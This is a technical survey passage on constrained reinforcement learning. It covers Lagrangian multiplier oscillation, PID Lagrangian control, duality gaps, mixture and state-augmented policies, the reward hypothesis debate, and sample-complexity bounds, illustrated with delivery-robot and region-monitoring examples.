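The multiplier adds up past violations. It rises while a cost is above its threshold, so the penalty is strongest when the cost comes back down to the threshold, and the cost keeps falling. The multiplier then declines until the cost climbs back to the threshold. The penalty is weakest at that point, so the cost overshoots again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the multiplier's behaviour as that of an integral controller, which sets its output from the accumulated error. A heater controlled this way would keep warming a cold room until the accumulated shortfall had been cancelled, and by then the room would be too hot. In their training runs, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, as it does in a badly tuned integral controller.

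A simplified case shows where the cycle comes from. Let e be the cost minus its threshold, and suppose that reward and cost are linear in the policy's parameters. Gradient steps on the policy make e fall at a rate that grows in proportion to the multiplier. The multiplier itself changes at rate αe, where α is its learning rate. Together these give

e″ = −αk e,

where k is the squared length of the cost's gradient and each prime means a rate of change over training time. This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, which swings forever. Curvature in the reward or cost can act as friction, and Platt and Barr proved in 1988 that the process converges if there is enough of it in every direction.

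Raising α shortens the cycle. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments with Doggo, higher learning rates for the multiplier reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but the highest rates also reduced the return. At those rates, the multiplier swung so sharply that training alternated between pursuing only the reward and only avoiding the cost.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

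Engineers usually stabilise an integral controller by adding two terms, one proportional to the current error and one based on its rate of change. The result is a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues applied the same remedy to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D g).

I is the running sum of e, reset to zero whenever it would become negative, and g is the latest increase in the cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier update.

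The proportional term responds to a violation at once and also weakens as soon as the cost starts to fall. In the simplified case, it adds friction:

e″ = −αk e − βk e′,

where β is the strength of the new term. The derivative term can act before any violation. If the cost per episode rises from 15 to 20 under a limit of 25, this term adds 5K_D to the multiplier. The integral term is still necessary, because the other two vanish once the cost settles at its threshold, and most problems need a lasting penalty to keep it there.

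Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO in four Safety Gym environments, again with one cost. Adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training across a wide range of learning rates, and returns stayed fairly high. In a test with the Doggo robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

A large multiplier makes the policy's gradient large, which can destabilise training, so Stooke and colleagues divided the whole gradient by 1 + λ. They also addressed the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards become 10 times as large, so does the right multiplier, and settings that worked before adjust it too slowly. They corrected for this by rescaling the cost's gradient to the length of the reward's gradient. Training then ran almost identically with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their original scale.

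Later tests of PID control have been less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In its car-and-goal task, PID control had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (13.7 against 16.7), but the costs of its worst 1 per cent of episodes were higher, starting at 83 rather than 64. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues agree that oscillation comes from multipliers lagging behind the policy, but write that PID control often fails to beat the ordinary update in practice.

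### One critic or several

How fast the multipliers change also affects how many critics an algorithm should have. RCPO and the algorithm of Panda and Bhatnagar each train a single critic on the weighted sum, so one network serves any number of costs. But the critic's target changes whenever a multiplier does, which makes the values it learned under the old multipliers slightly wrong.

Suppose a multiplier rises by 0.5. A critic that was accurate before the change now overstates the weighted total by 20 in a state with an expected future cost of 40, but by only 1 in a state with an expected future cost of 2. Until the critic relearns, the policy update is biased towards the higher-cost state. Slow multipliers keep this error small, which is one reason a single critic suits the three-speed scheme.

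When the reward and each cost have separate critics, no critic's target depends on the multipliers. The algorithm can combine the critics' estimates as V_r − Σ_i λ_i V_i, using the current multipliers. Stooke and colleagues chose separate critics because PID control can change λ quickly. CPO needs separate advantage estimates because each cost has its own inequality in the update.

Separate critics require m + 1 estimates instead of one, although the networks can share most of their parameters, as they did in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. Each cost critic's error is also multiplied by its λ_i, so a large multiplier amplifies it. Separate critics still have to track a changing policy, whatever the multipliers are.

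An algorithm with a single critic must still track each cost V_i to update the multipliers, because it can't determine from the weighted sum which threshold the policy has broken.

### The same methods in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as the most widely used approach to safe reinforcement learning, and name PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and a version built on the soft actor-critic algorithm. Their own method uses a neural network as the multiplier, which gives each state its own penalty, and adds a quadratic penalty to reduce oscillation. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) continues the three-speed line of work, with one multiplier per cost and the same rule that keeps each multiplier from falling below zero.

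CPO also remains a reference point despite its poor results in Safety Gym. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on its constrained trust-region step. The underlying problem has changed little, though researchers no longer always write the costs by hand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) still limit the expected total cost, but they learn the cost function from people's comparisons of pairs of episodes. They warn that the standard way of learning from comparisons can rank episodes correctly and still underestimate the average cost, because a few very costly episodes contribute so much to it. A multiplier updated using such an estimate would stop rising while the true cost was still over its limit.

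## 2019 to 2021: why the right weights do not give the right policy

By 2019, primal-dual methods had convergence theorems, but none of these bounded how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem. It extended strong duality, which Altman's textbook had established for finite CMDPs, to continuous states and actions, and showed that it nearly holds for sufficiently flexible neural networks. Two years later, the same four researchers published an example in which the optimal multipliers give no information about the optimal policy. The two results are compatible because strong duality concerns the best achievable value, whereas an operator needs a policy that achieves it.

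### No duality gap without convexity

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest Lagrangian bound and the best reward. Nonconvex problems often have one, and a CMDP is nonconvex in the action probabilities. For example, in the earlier process that starts on the left, averaging the action probabilities of "always stay" and "move at once" gives the left-hand state a share of about 0.18, whereas the average of the two policies' shares is 0.55.

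Paternain and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at how the best reward changes with the thresholds. Given two sets of thresholds and the best policy for each, averaging the two policies' occupancy measures gives the occupancy measure of another policy, whose reward and costs are the averages of the original ones. This policy meets the averaged thresholds, so the best reward there is at least the average of the two best rewards. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the thresholds, and by a standard theorem of convex analysis, concavity and Slater's condition together rule out a duality gap.

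If the delivery robot can use only deterministic policies, its best reward is not a concave function of the nuisance threshold. With the strain limit held at 1, the robot can only wait at a nuisance threshold of 1, for a reward of 0, but it can take the short cut at a threshold of 5, for a reward of 5. Concavity would require a reward of at least 2.5 at a threshold of 3, but the robot still has to wait and earns 0.

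A neural network with finitely many parameters cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues call a class of policies ε-universal if, for any policy at all, some member of the class has action probabilities within a total distance ε of it in every state. Small errors could in principle build up over an infinite run, but discounting keeps the difference between the occupancy measures below ε/(1 − γ). The lowest dual value then falls short of the best reward by at most

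(B_r + B_c Σ_i λ_i) ε / (1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c bound the reward and the costs at a single step, and the multipliers come from the same problem with slightly tighter thresholds. This formula uses plain discounted sums, without the factor 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, rewards and costs are at most 1, the multipliers sum to 4 and ε is 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.5, on totals that can reach 100.

They concede that most networks in use are not universal in this sense, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a policy can steer roughly left or roughly right, but it cannot choose between hard left and hard right with equal probability, the kind of choice a constrained problem may require.

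Paternain and colleagues concluded that the constrained problem and the weighted sum are equivalent in that both trace the same Pareto front, and that primal-dual algorithms spare designers an exhaustive search over weights. They also wrote that these algorithms converge to the optimal solution. However, their convergence theorem only bounds the value of the dual function after a given number of multiplier updates, and does not establish how the policy behaves at that point.

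Their experiment could hardly have shown the difference. An agent on a grid can reach its goal over a short, unsafe bridge or by a longer route over a safe one, and it must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The duality gap vanished when they solved each weighted problem exactly, and shrank more slowly when they took only a single gradient step. The agent learned to cross the safe bridge in both cases. The true optimum would use the unsafe bridge in about one episode in a hundred, so a deterministic policy that never uses it is almost as good.

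### Ties at the optimal multipliers

The optimal multipliers λ\* make the dual value equal to the best reward, but solving the ordinary MDP with reward r − Σ_i λ\*_i c_i does not always give a policy that solves the constrained problem. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the argument that it does "seriously flawed", and the mistake is sometimes called the scalarisation fallacy. If the argument were right, every feasible CMDP would have a deterministic solution, as every ordinary MDP does, but the robot's problem has none.

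Optimal policies maximise the Lagrangian at λ\*, but Chen and colleagues stress that other policies may maximise it too. At the robot's optimal multipliers, 1.25 and 1, every policy has the same Lagrangian value, including those that break a limit. Waiting all day earns nothing, but it reaches that value because the Lagrangian adds 2.25 for the slack it leaves.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses uniformly at random, Alice breaks even on average with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Only the uniform strategy leaves him nothing to exploit. In a CMDP, the policy corresponds to Alice's strategy and the multipliers to Bob's. A policy solves the CMDP only if no change in the multipliers could lower its Lagrangian. Always driving fast fails this test because a larger multiplier on strain would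 lower its Lagrangian.

Changing the weights slightly breaks the tie but does not help. At (1.2, 1) the robot always drives fast, at (1.25, 0.9) it always takes the short cut, and at (1.3, 1.1) it always waits.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ties must be common. When only a randomised policy can solve a CMDP, some deterministic policy also maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*, so at least two policies tie. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*, that policy is the solution, and an ordinary primal-dual method approaches it.

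### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that monitors two regions from a base. From the base, it must move to region 1 or region 2. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. In the notation used here, the reward is 1 for each step at the base, the cost for each region is −1 for each step spent there, and both thresholds are −1/3. The reward and costs are averaged over the long run.

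Any policy that meets the constraints must spend at least two thirds of its time in the two regions combined, so it can spend at most one third at the base. A policy that chooses between the two available moves with equal probability in every state spends a third of its time in each place, so it is optimal.

We can look for weights that produce this policy in the weighted problem, where a step at the base earns 1 and a step in region i earns λ_i. Staying in region i permanently earns λ_i per step, while alternating between that region and the base earns an average of (1 + λ_i)/2, so which of the two earns more depends on whether λ_i is above or below 1.

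| Multipliers | Policies that maximise the weighted sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Half the time at the base | The regions get half the time and need two thirds |
| Unequal, the larger above 1 | Stay in that region for good | The other region gets no time |
| One equal to 1, the other below | Avoid the region with the lower multiplier | That region gets no time |
| Equal and above 1 | Settle in either region for good | The base gets no time |
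| Both equal to 1 | Every policy | All of the failures above, and the optimum |

With equal multipliers above 1, the agent can toss a coin at the start to decide where to settle. This satisfies both constraints in expectation but earns a reward of 0. With both multipliers at 1, the dual value is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which equals the best reward, so strong duality holds. But strong duality doesn't help find the policy, because choosing the right one among all policies is the original problem.

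An agent with a little memory can also spend a third of the time in each place without flipping the coin, by repeating the tour base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2.

### The robot's multipliers, round by round

A primal-dual method keeps adjusting the multipliers, and the policy in response, instead of stopping at λ\* to choose among tied policies. The table shows this for the delivery robot, starting with multipliers of zero and a step size of 0.1. Waiting always has a weighted reward of 0. In each round, the robot takes the action with the highest weighted reward, and waits if waiting ties for highest. Each multiplier then changes by the step size times the difference between that action's cost and the threshold.

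| Round | λ_1 (strain) | λ_2 (nuisance) | Weighted reward, fast | Weighted reward, short cut | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Fast |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 4.8 | 5 | Short cut |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 3 | Fast |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3 | Fast |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3 | Short cut |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1 | Fast |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | Fast |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | Short cut |
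| 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −1 | Wait |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Fast |
| 11 | 1.4 | 1.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | Wait |
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | Wait |
| 13 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Short cut |

The robot does not wait in the first eight rounds, because the multipliers are still too low. The multipliers are (1.2, 1.2) at the start of round 9 and again at the start of round 29, and rounds 9 to 28 then repeat forever. In each cycle of 20 rounds, the robot drives fast 5 times, takes the short cut 3 times and waits 12 times. These shares of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60 are exactly those of the optimal policy.

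Over a full cycle the multipliers return to their starting values without touching zero, so their increases and decreases cancel and the average of each cost equals its threshold. If f and k are the shares of driving fast and taking the short cut, then 4f = 1 and f + 5k = 1, and only the optimal shares satisfy both equations.

Counting from round 1, the shares are 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43 after 28 rounds, and about 0.253, 0.152 and 0.595 after 1,008 rounds. The robot's behaviour over time is nearly optimal, but no single round's policy is. If an engineer stops training and deploys the current policy, the robot strains its motor, annoys people or stays in the depot.

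### Do slow multipliers make the policy oscillate?

In the table, the robot finds the best response before each multiplier update, which is the idealised form of the three-speed scheme with its slow multipliers. Szepesvári objects that this approach "just cannot work" because the policy will keep swinging between deterministic extremes. He is surprised that nearly every paper on learning in CMDPs with two speeds of updating uses it.

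He supports this with a simulation of one state and two actions. The first action loses one unit of reward, the second loses nothing, and the policy must take the first at least half the time. If x is the probability of the first action, the solution is x = 1/2, with a multiplier of 1. When he used a step size of 1/k for the policy and 1/√k for the multiplier at the k-th update, x settled towards 1/2. When he swapped the step sizes, the multiplier converged but x kept swinging. The best x is 0 when the multiplier is below 1 and 1 when it is above 1, so a policy that updates quickly keeps moving towards one and then the other as the multiplier crosses 1.

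Szepesvári's own proposal, to update the multipliers quickly and the policy slowly, also has problems. He finds it worrying that the scheme oscillates and converges slowly even in this tiny example. A rough calculation shows why it is slow. When the steps are small, the size of the swing in x is proportional to the fourth root of the ratio of the policy's step size to the multiplier's. With a policy step of 1/k and a multiplier step of 1/√k, the swing shrinks like the eighth root of 1/k, so halving it takes 256 times as many updates. He also had no complete proof that the scheme works, and listed finding one as an open question. Danskin's theorem, which motivates the scheme, requires a smoothness that the Lagrangian of a CMDP lacks.

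The older methods achieve more than "cannot work" suggests. With shrinking steps, their multipliers approach the optimal values, as Borkar's envelope argument was meant to establish (though Szepesvári reads Borkar as suggesting that the policy converges too). Their policies also meet the constraints on average over training, as the robot's do. If one policy is the unique maximiser at λ\*, they find it. An entropy bonus guarantees a unique maximiser but slightly changes the problem being solved. Szepesvári himself sees a practical advantage in slow multipliers, because they let a designer reuse any existing algorithm for ordinary MDPs, whereas a slow policy requires a gradient-like method and a harder analysis. But his objection still holds against the claim that matters most to users, that the policy at the end of training solves the problem.

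Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the swings when they trained a primal-dual method on the monitoring problem for 400,000 short runs. The first multiplier passed 1 at about run 382,000, but the policy did not switch to staying in region 1 until about run 390,000, because it had to relearn that behaviour from scratch. Meanwhile, both the multiplier and the shortfall in region 1 kept growing.

### Returning every policy from training

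If the policies from training are individually wrong but their average behaviour is right, one remedy is to keep them all. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) introduces ApproPO, an algorithm that does this by returning a mixture of the policies.

They treat the problem as a repeated game. One player chooses weights by gradient steps, much like the multiplier update. The other responds with the best policy for those weights, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can find. The players' latest moves may not converge, but the averages of their moves converge to a solution because the first player's accumulated regret, its loss compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

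ApproPO looks for a policy whose vector of expected totals lies in a chosen convex set. After T rounds, the mixture's distance from the set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε_1)/√T + ε_0 + 2ε_1,

where B bounds the length of the cost vector at each step, ε_0 is the error in finding the best policy and ε_1 is the error in measuring its costs. More rounds reduce only the term with √T. With B = 1, γ = 0.99 and no errors, it takes 10,000 rounds to come within 1 of the set on plain discounted totals, or 0.01 per step. Since every round calls for a trained policy, this would be hopeless if each one started from nothing. Miryoosefi and colleagues therefore store all earlier policies with their measured costs. If a stored policy is good enough for the new weights they reuse it, and otherwise they continue training from the best one in store.

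ApproPO can also maximise a reward by treating it as another constraint and searching for the highest level that remains feasible, as Gattami and colleagues did. The convex set allows requirements that cannot be stated directly as a list of thresholds, such as visiting the squares of a grid about equally often.

They compared ApproPO with RCPO on a small version of the rover-and-rocks grid. The probability of hitting a rock had to stay below 0.2, and ApproPO also had to reach a reward slightly below RCPO's final one. Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's in a similar number of steps, about 8,000. It also met all its constraints when they added a limit on how unevenly the rover visited the grid, which RCPO cannot handle. The comparison is good evidence that ApproPO handles a wider range of constraints. It is little evidence that mixing policies was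 necessary, since RCPO's single policy did about as well on the original task.

In principle a mixture of m + 1 policies is enough, but the guarantee for ApproPO applies to the average over all T rounds, so an operator who uses neural networks may have to store many of them. Averaging the networks' parameters does not reproduce the mixture, because the resulting network need not behave like any of the originals. Averaging their action probabilities in each state also fails, as it did for the process that starts on the left. One can average the occupancy measures and convert the result into a stationary policy, but this requires knowing how often each policy visits each state.

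### Updating the multipliers while the policy is in use

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the switching continue after training. Their method, state augmentation, gives the policy the current multipliers as an input alongside the state. During training, the algorithm samples many fixed values of the multipliers and learns the best policy for each. In use, the multipliers start at zero, and after every fixed number of steps each one rises or falls according to the costs just incurred. A robot trained this way would follow the table above during its working day. It would switch as soon as a multiplier crossed a boundary, without the delay of 8,000 runs, because it would already have learned how to respond.

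Each multiplier adds up past violations, scaled by the step size η, so it also serves as the agent's record of them. When this total grows large, the agent changes its behaviour to reduce it.

They prove that, with probability one, the long-run average of every cost in a single run meets its threshold, and that the expected long-run average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B bounds the gap between costs and thresholds. The cost guarantee follows from the update rule. The floor at zero can only raise a multiplier, so if λ_i starts at zero, after K rounds it is at least η times the total excess of cost i over its threshold. The average excess is then at most λ_i/(ηK), which goes to zero as K grows if the multipliers stay bounded, as Slater's condition ensures. The robot's multipliers never exceed 1.5, so after 1,000 rounds with η = 0.1 neither cost can average more than 0.015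 above its limit.

This guarantee is stronger than a mixture's because it covers each long run, not just the average over many runs. But the theorem assumes that the policy is exactly the best response to every value of the multipliers, and that the costs in each round are unbiased estimates of the policy's long-run costs. Another version drops the second assumption but requires sufficiently long rounds.

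More importantly, a long-run average does not reflect how a run begins. The robot averages 2.5 on both costs in its first eight rounds, when the limit on each is 1. If each round is one step and γ is 0.9, its discounted strain is about 1.93, nearly twice the limit. Starting both multipliers at 1.2 reduces this to about 1.07. A smaller step size tightens the bound on lost reward but makes the opening phase proportionally longer.

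In the main experiment, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in them. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. There was no reward to maximise, so the experiment tests only the guarantee on costs, not the one on reward.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to teams of agents that exchange messages to agree on the multipliers. The remaining violation shrinks with a smaller multiplier step, a more flexible policy class and more rounds of messages. The experiments use a constant step size, so the multipliers end up near their optimal values without reaching them. The robot's multipliers also end up near the optimum, averaging 1.29 and 1.11 over a cycle, compared with optimal values of 1.25 and 1.

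Both remedies leave the operator with something more complicated than a single policy. Algorithms whose last iterate converges appeared from 2022 onwards.

### Goals that depend on the whole occupancy measure

The same difficulty also arises in problems without thresholds. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues study problems that minimise a convex function f of the occupancy measure. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which f is linear. Other examples include imitating an expert, where f is the distance to the expert's occupancy measure, and exploring as evenly as possible, where f is the negative entropy. CMDPs are also included if constraints are allowed.

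For some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the goal. For example, no reward function makes splitting time evenly over the robot's three actions the only optimal choice. If one action has the highest reward, the robot will always choose it, and if all three rewards are equal, every policy is optimal.

Changing the reward during training can lead to the optimum. Zahavy and colleagues define a game in which a cost player issues a new reward function in every round and a policy player responds with any standard learning algorithm. A simple cost player uses the negative gradient of f at the average occupancy measure so far. For the entropy goal, the reward for an action taken a fraction x(a) of the time is −log x(a) − 1, so the rarest action always has the highest reward. The average occupancy measure then approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√K after K rounds.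 Several published algorithms, including ApproPO and the Lagrangian methods for CMDPs, are versions of this game.

Recent algorithms for such goals still usually return a mixture of policies. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) use a reward that depends on the policy in every round, and return a policy drawn uniformly from all rounds. They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in known features. If the algorithm reuses data from earlier rounds, the number of episodes it needs to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the policy class. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same dependence on ε under comparable assumptions.

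### Can one reward express any goal?

Szepesvári concludes that Sutton's reward hypothesis is too limiting for anyone whose problem includes constraints on expected totals, since combining the rewards into one will not solve such a problem. He still supports research on single rewards, because the methods for CMDPs all use an ordinary learning algorithm inside a loop that adjusts the weights. Better algorithms for one reward therefore help with several.

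State augmentation does not rescue the hypothesis, even though the weighted reward is a fixed function of the state, the action and the multipliers. The agent maximises this reward only with the multipliers held fixed, and a separate rule updates them. If the agent could plan for these updates, it might deliberately neglect a region to increase the reward it would later receive for visiting it.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reply to Szepesvári by proving that a single reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth, which concerns time, requires that putting the same first step before two possible futures scale the strength of the preference between them by a fixed discount for that step.

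Preferences based on a CMDP can violate the axiom of independence. According to this axiom, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. Bowling and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions and four histories, and the delivery robot provides another. In the robot example, A and C both mean waiting all day, and B means driving fast all day. The operator prefers A to B because B breaks the limit on strain. Now suppose one gamble gives A with probability 1/4 and another gives B with probability 1/4, and both give C otherwise. The gamble with A still earns nothing. The gamble with B earns 1.5 and has an expected strain of exactly 1, which the limit allows, so the operator prefers the gamble with B.

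For Bowling and colleagues, the constrained objective is therefore not a goal in the hypothesis's sense, so it does not refute the hypothesis. How convincing this is depends on how strictly one thinks preferences must satisfy independence. If a single robot makes one trip, it does seem odd that driving fast should become acceptable merely because the robot might have stayed at home. But when an agency maintains thousands of miles of road under a shared budget, how much it should spend on one road does depend on what it spends on the others. A fixed penalty per unit of cost cannot enforce that budget when several plans tie under the penalty.

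## 2020 to 2023: one analysis for the reward and every cost

The same proof can usually cover the reward and every cost, even though a single reward function cannot replace them. In *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020) write m for a function that may be the reward or the use of any resource, and prove several lemmas for m. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* uses a diamond symbol in the same way.

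The same analysis covers the reward and every cost because the policy and the transition probabilities alone determine how often the process visits each state-action pair. A reward or cost function only assigns a number to each pair, so its expected total is linear in both the occupancy measure x and the function. A lemma that holds for every function with values between 0 and 1 therefore applies to the reward r and to each of the m costs c_1 to c_m.

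### Four results that hold for any function

Let u stand for the reward or any cost. For a fixed policy π, let v_u(s) be the plain discounted total expected from state s, and q_u(s, a) the total expected when the first action is a. The Bellman equation links the two:

q_u(s, a) = u(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v_u(s′), where v_u(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) q_u(s, a).

This is a system of linear equations, and u appears only in the constant terms. Solving it for r − λc_1 therefore gives the same result as solving it separately for r and c_1, then subtracting λ times the second solution from the first. The equation for the best policy takes a maximum over actions instead of an average, so it isn't linear, and the best achievable total of r − λc_1 can't be calculated from the best totals of r and c_1.

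Per-step values are V_u(π) = (1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s) v_u(s), as before. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, compares two policies exactly:

V_u(π′) − V_u(π) = Σ x′(s, a) A_u(s, a).

Here x′ is the occupancy measure of the new policy π′, and A_u(s, a) = q_u(s, a) − v_u(s) is the advantage under the old one. The proof multiplies the flow constraint of x′ for each state by v_u(s) and adds up the results:

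Σ x′(s, a) [ v_u(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v_u(s′) ] = (1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s) v_u(s) = V_u(π).

Subtracting this from V_u(π′) = Σ x′(s, a) u(s, a) leaves the advantages.

Suppose the process starts on the left, where it can stay or move right for good, with γ = 0.9, and u is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. If the old policy moves right at once, its total from the left is 1, so V_u is 0.1. Staying for one step before following the old policy gives 1.9, an advantage of 0.9. A new policy that always stays has this advantage at every step, so V_u rises by 0.9 to 1. If u is instead a cost of 2 per step on the right, the old policy's total from the left is 18, staying has an advantage of 0.9 × 18 − 18 = −1.8, and the new policy lowers V_u from 1.8 to 0. The two calculations differ only in their advantages. CPO predicts a new policy's cost with the same formula, but uses the old policy's state shares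 in place of the new ones.

For a policy with parameters θ, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which V_u rises fastest:

∇V_u(π) = Σ x(s, a) q_u(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s).

The policy gradient raises the probability of an action in proportion to q_u, the expected total of u that follows it. Because q_u is linear in u, the gradient of the Lagrangian has q_r − Σ_i λ_i q_i in place of q_u. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) proves this version for one cost, assuming that reward and cost are expected totals with the same discount factor.

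The fourth result concerns learning from data. Suppose a learner has estimates û and P̂ of the function and the transition probabilities, and computes the value V̂_u(π) from them. The same flow constraint gives

V̂_u(π) − V_u(π) = Σ x(s, a) [ û(s, a) − u(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) v̂_u(s′) ].

This is the simulation lemma. Brantley and colleagues call the bracket a Bellman error and use the version for episodes of fixed length. If u is known and lies between 0 and 1, and P̂ always gives the probability of any set of next states to within ε, the value is off by at most γε/(1 − γ) per step. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.09. The bound is the same for every such u, so it applies to the reward and to every cost.

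### Weighted sums and shared data

All four results carry over to the weighted reward r − Σ_i λ_i c_i, since it is also a function of state and action. If the reward and costs lie between 0 and 1, the weighted reward can range from −Σ_i λ_i to 1, so any bound proportional to the range grows by a factor of 1 + Σ_i λ_i. This is one reason analyses of primal-dual methods need Slater's condition, which keeps the multipliers finite.

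The functions also share their data. When a learner takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it observes the reward and all m costs for that transition. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2021) uses each transition to update separate critics for the reward and every cost. An additional cost function therefore requires more memory and arithmetic but no additional steps in the environment. However, all the estimates must be accurate at the same time.

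### What an extra cost adds to the sample size

Suppose we want to estimate m + 1 expected totals for one fixed policy by averaging n episodes, with every total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, each average misses its target by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The union bound says that the probability of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. All the estimates are therefore accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if

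n ≥ ln(2(m + 1)/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both 0.05, one cost requires 877 episodes and 100 costs require 1,661. The union bound holds even though all the totals come from the same episodes, because it does not require the errors to be independent.

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, found the same logarithmic growth for the harder task of finding a nearly optimal policy. They assume that the reward and costs are known and the transition probabilities are not. Their learner samples every state-action pair equally often, builds a set of transition models that fit the data, and uses an extended linear program to find the best combination of a policy and a model from this set. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the policy's total reward is within ε of the best and every total cost is at most ε over its threshold, with probability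 at least 1 − δ, after

(256/ε²) S² A H³ log(12(m + 2)SAH/δ)

samples in total, provided that ε is small enough. With 20 states, three actions, ten steps and δ = 0.05, going from one cost to 100 raises this number by 27 per cent.

The formula is useful for such comparisons but not for planning an experiment. With ε = 0.1 and one cost, it gives a figure of about 400 billion samples for a process with 60 state-action pairs. It is an upper bound with a loose constant, and HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues knew of no lower bounds for CMDPs to compare it with.

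Even the logarithm may be avoidable in their setting. They prove that the model error is small for one function, then take a union bound over all the functions. But the simulation lemma shows that sufficiently accurate estimates of the transition probabilities give accurate values for every bounded function, so a single bound on the transition error could cover them all. The union bound is needed when the learner must also estimate each cost from noisy observations.

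The factor S², by contrast, arises because a CMDP may have no policy that is best from every state. Proofs for MDPs without constraints use such a policy to reduce the dependence on the number of states to S. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues can't rely on one, so they need their estimates to hold for all policies at once. Their proof still covers the reward and every cost. Brantley and colleagues face the same problem when the learner has to explore by acting, and their sample size also grows as S²A H³/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

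### Exploring before choosing the weights

Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recover this property by searching over weights on the reward and costs instead of over policies, since fixing the weights gives an ordinary MDP. If a learner knows the transitions well enough to solve that MDP for any weights, it needs little more data to solve a constrained problem.

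In the exploration phase, their method ignores the reward and costs. It assigns a bonus to each state-action pair it has rarely tried, computes the policy with the highest total bonus, runs that policy and updates its count of visits to each pair. In the planning phase, it plays the same repeated game as ApproPO, but it computes each policy from the stored data and runs it for only one episode to measure its total reward and costs. Like ApproPO, it returns a mixture policy and can treat the reward as another constraint. After exploration, a run of the planning phase needs only about H² log(m/δ)/ε² further episodes.

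For d functions, the whole method takes about

min{d, S} H⁴ S A / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less when ε is small. The factor d comes from a union bound over weights. For N functions fixed in advance, the sample size grows with log N. But a set of weights is a point in a d-dimensional ball, and there are infinitely many, so the proof uses a finite grid fine enough that every point of the ball is close to a grid point. A grid with spacing ε needs up to (1 + 2/ε)^d points, whose logarithm is d log(1 + 2/ε). With five functions and ε = 0.1, there are about 4 million grid points, but the logarithm is only 15.

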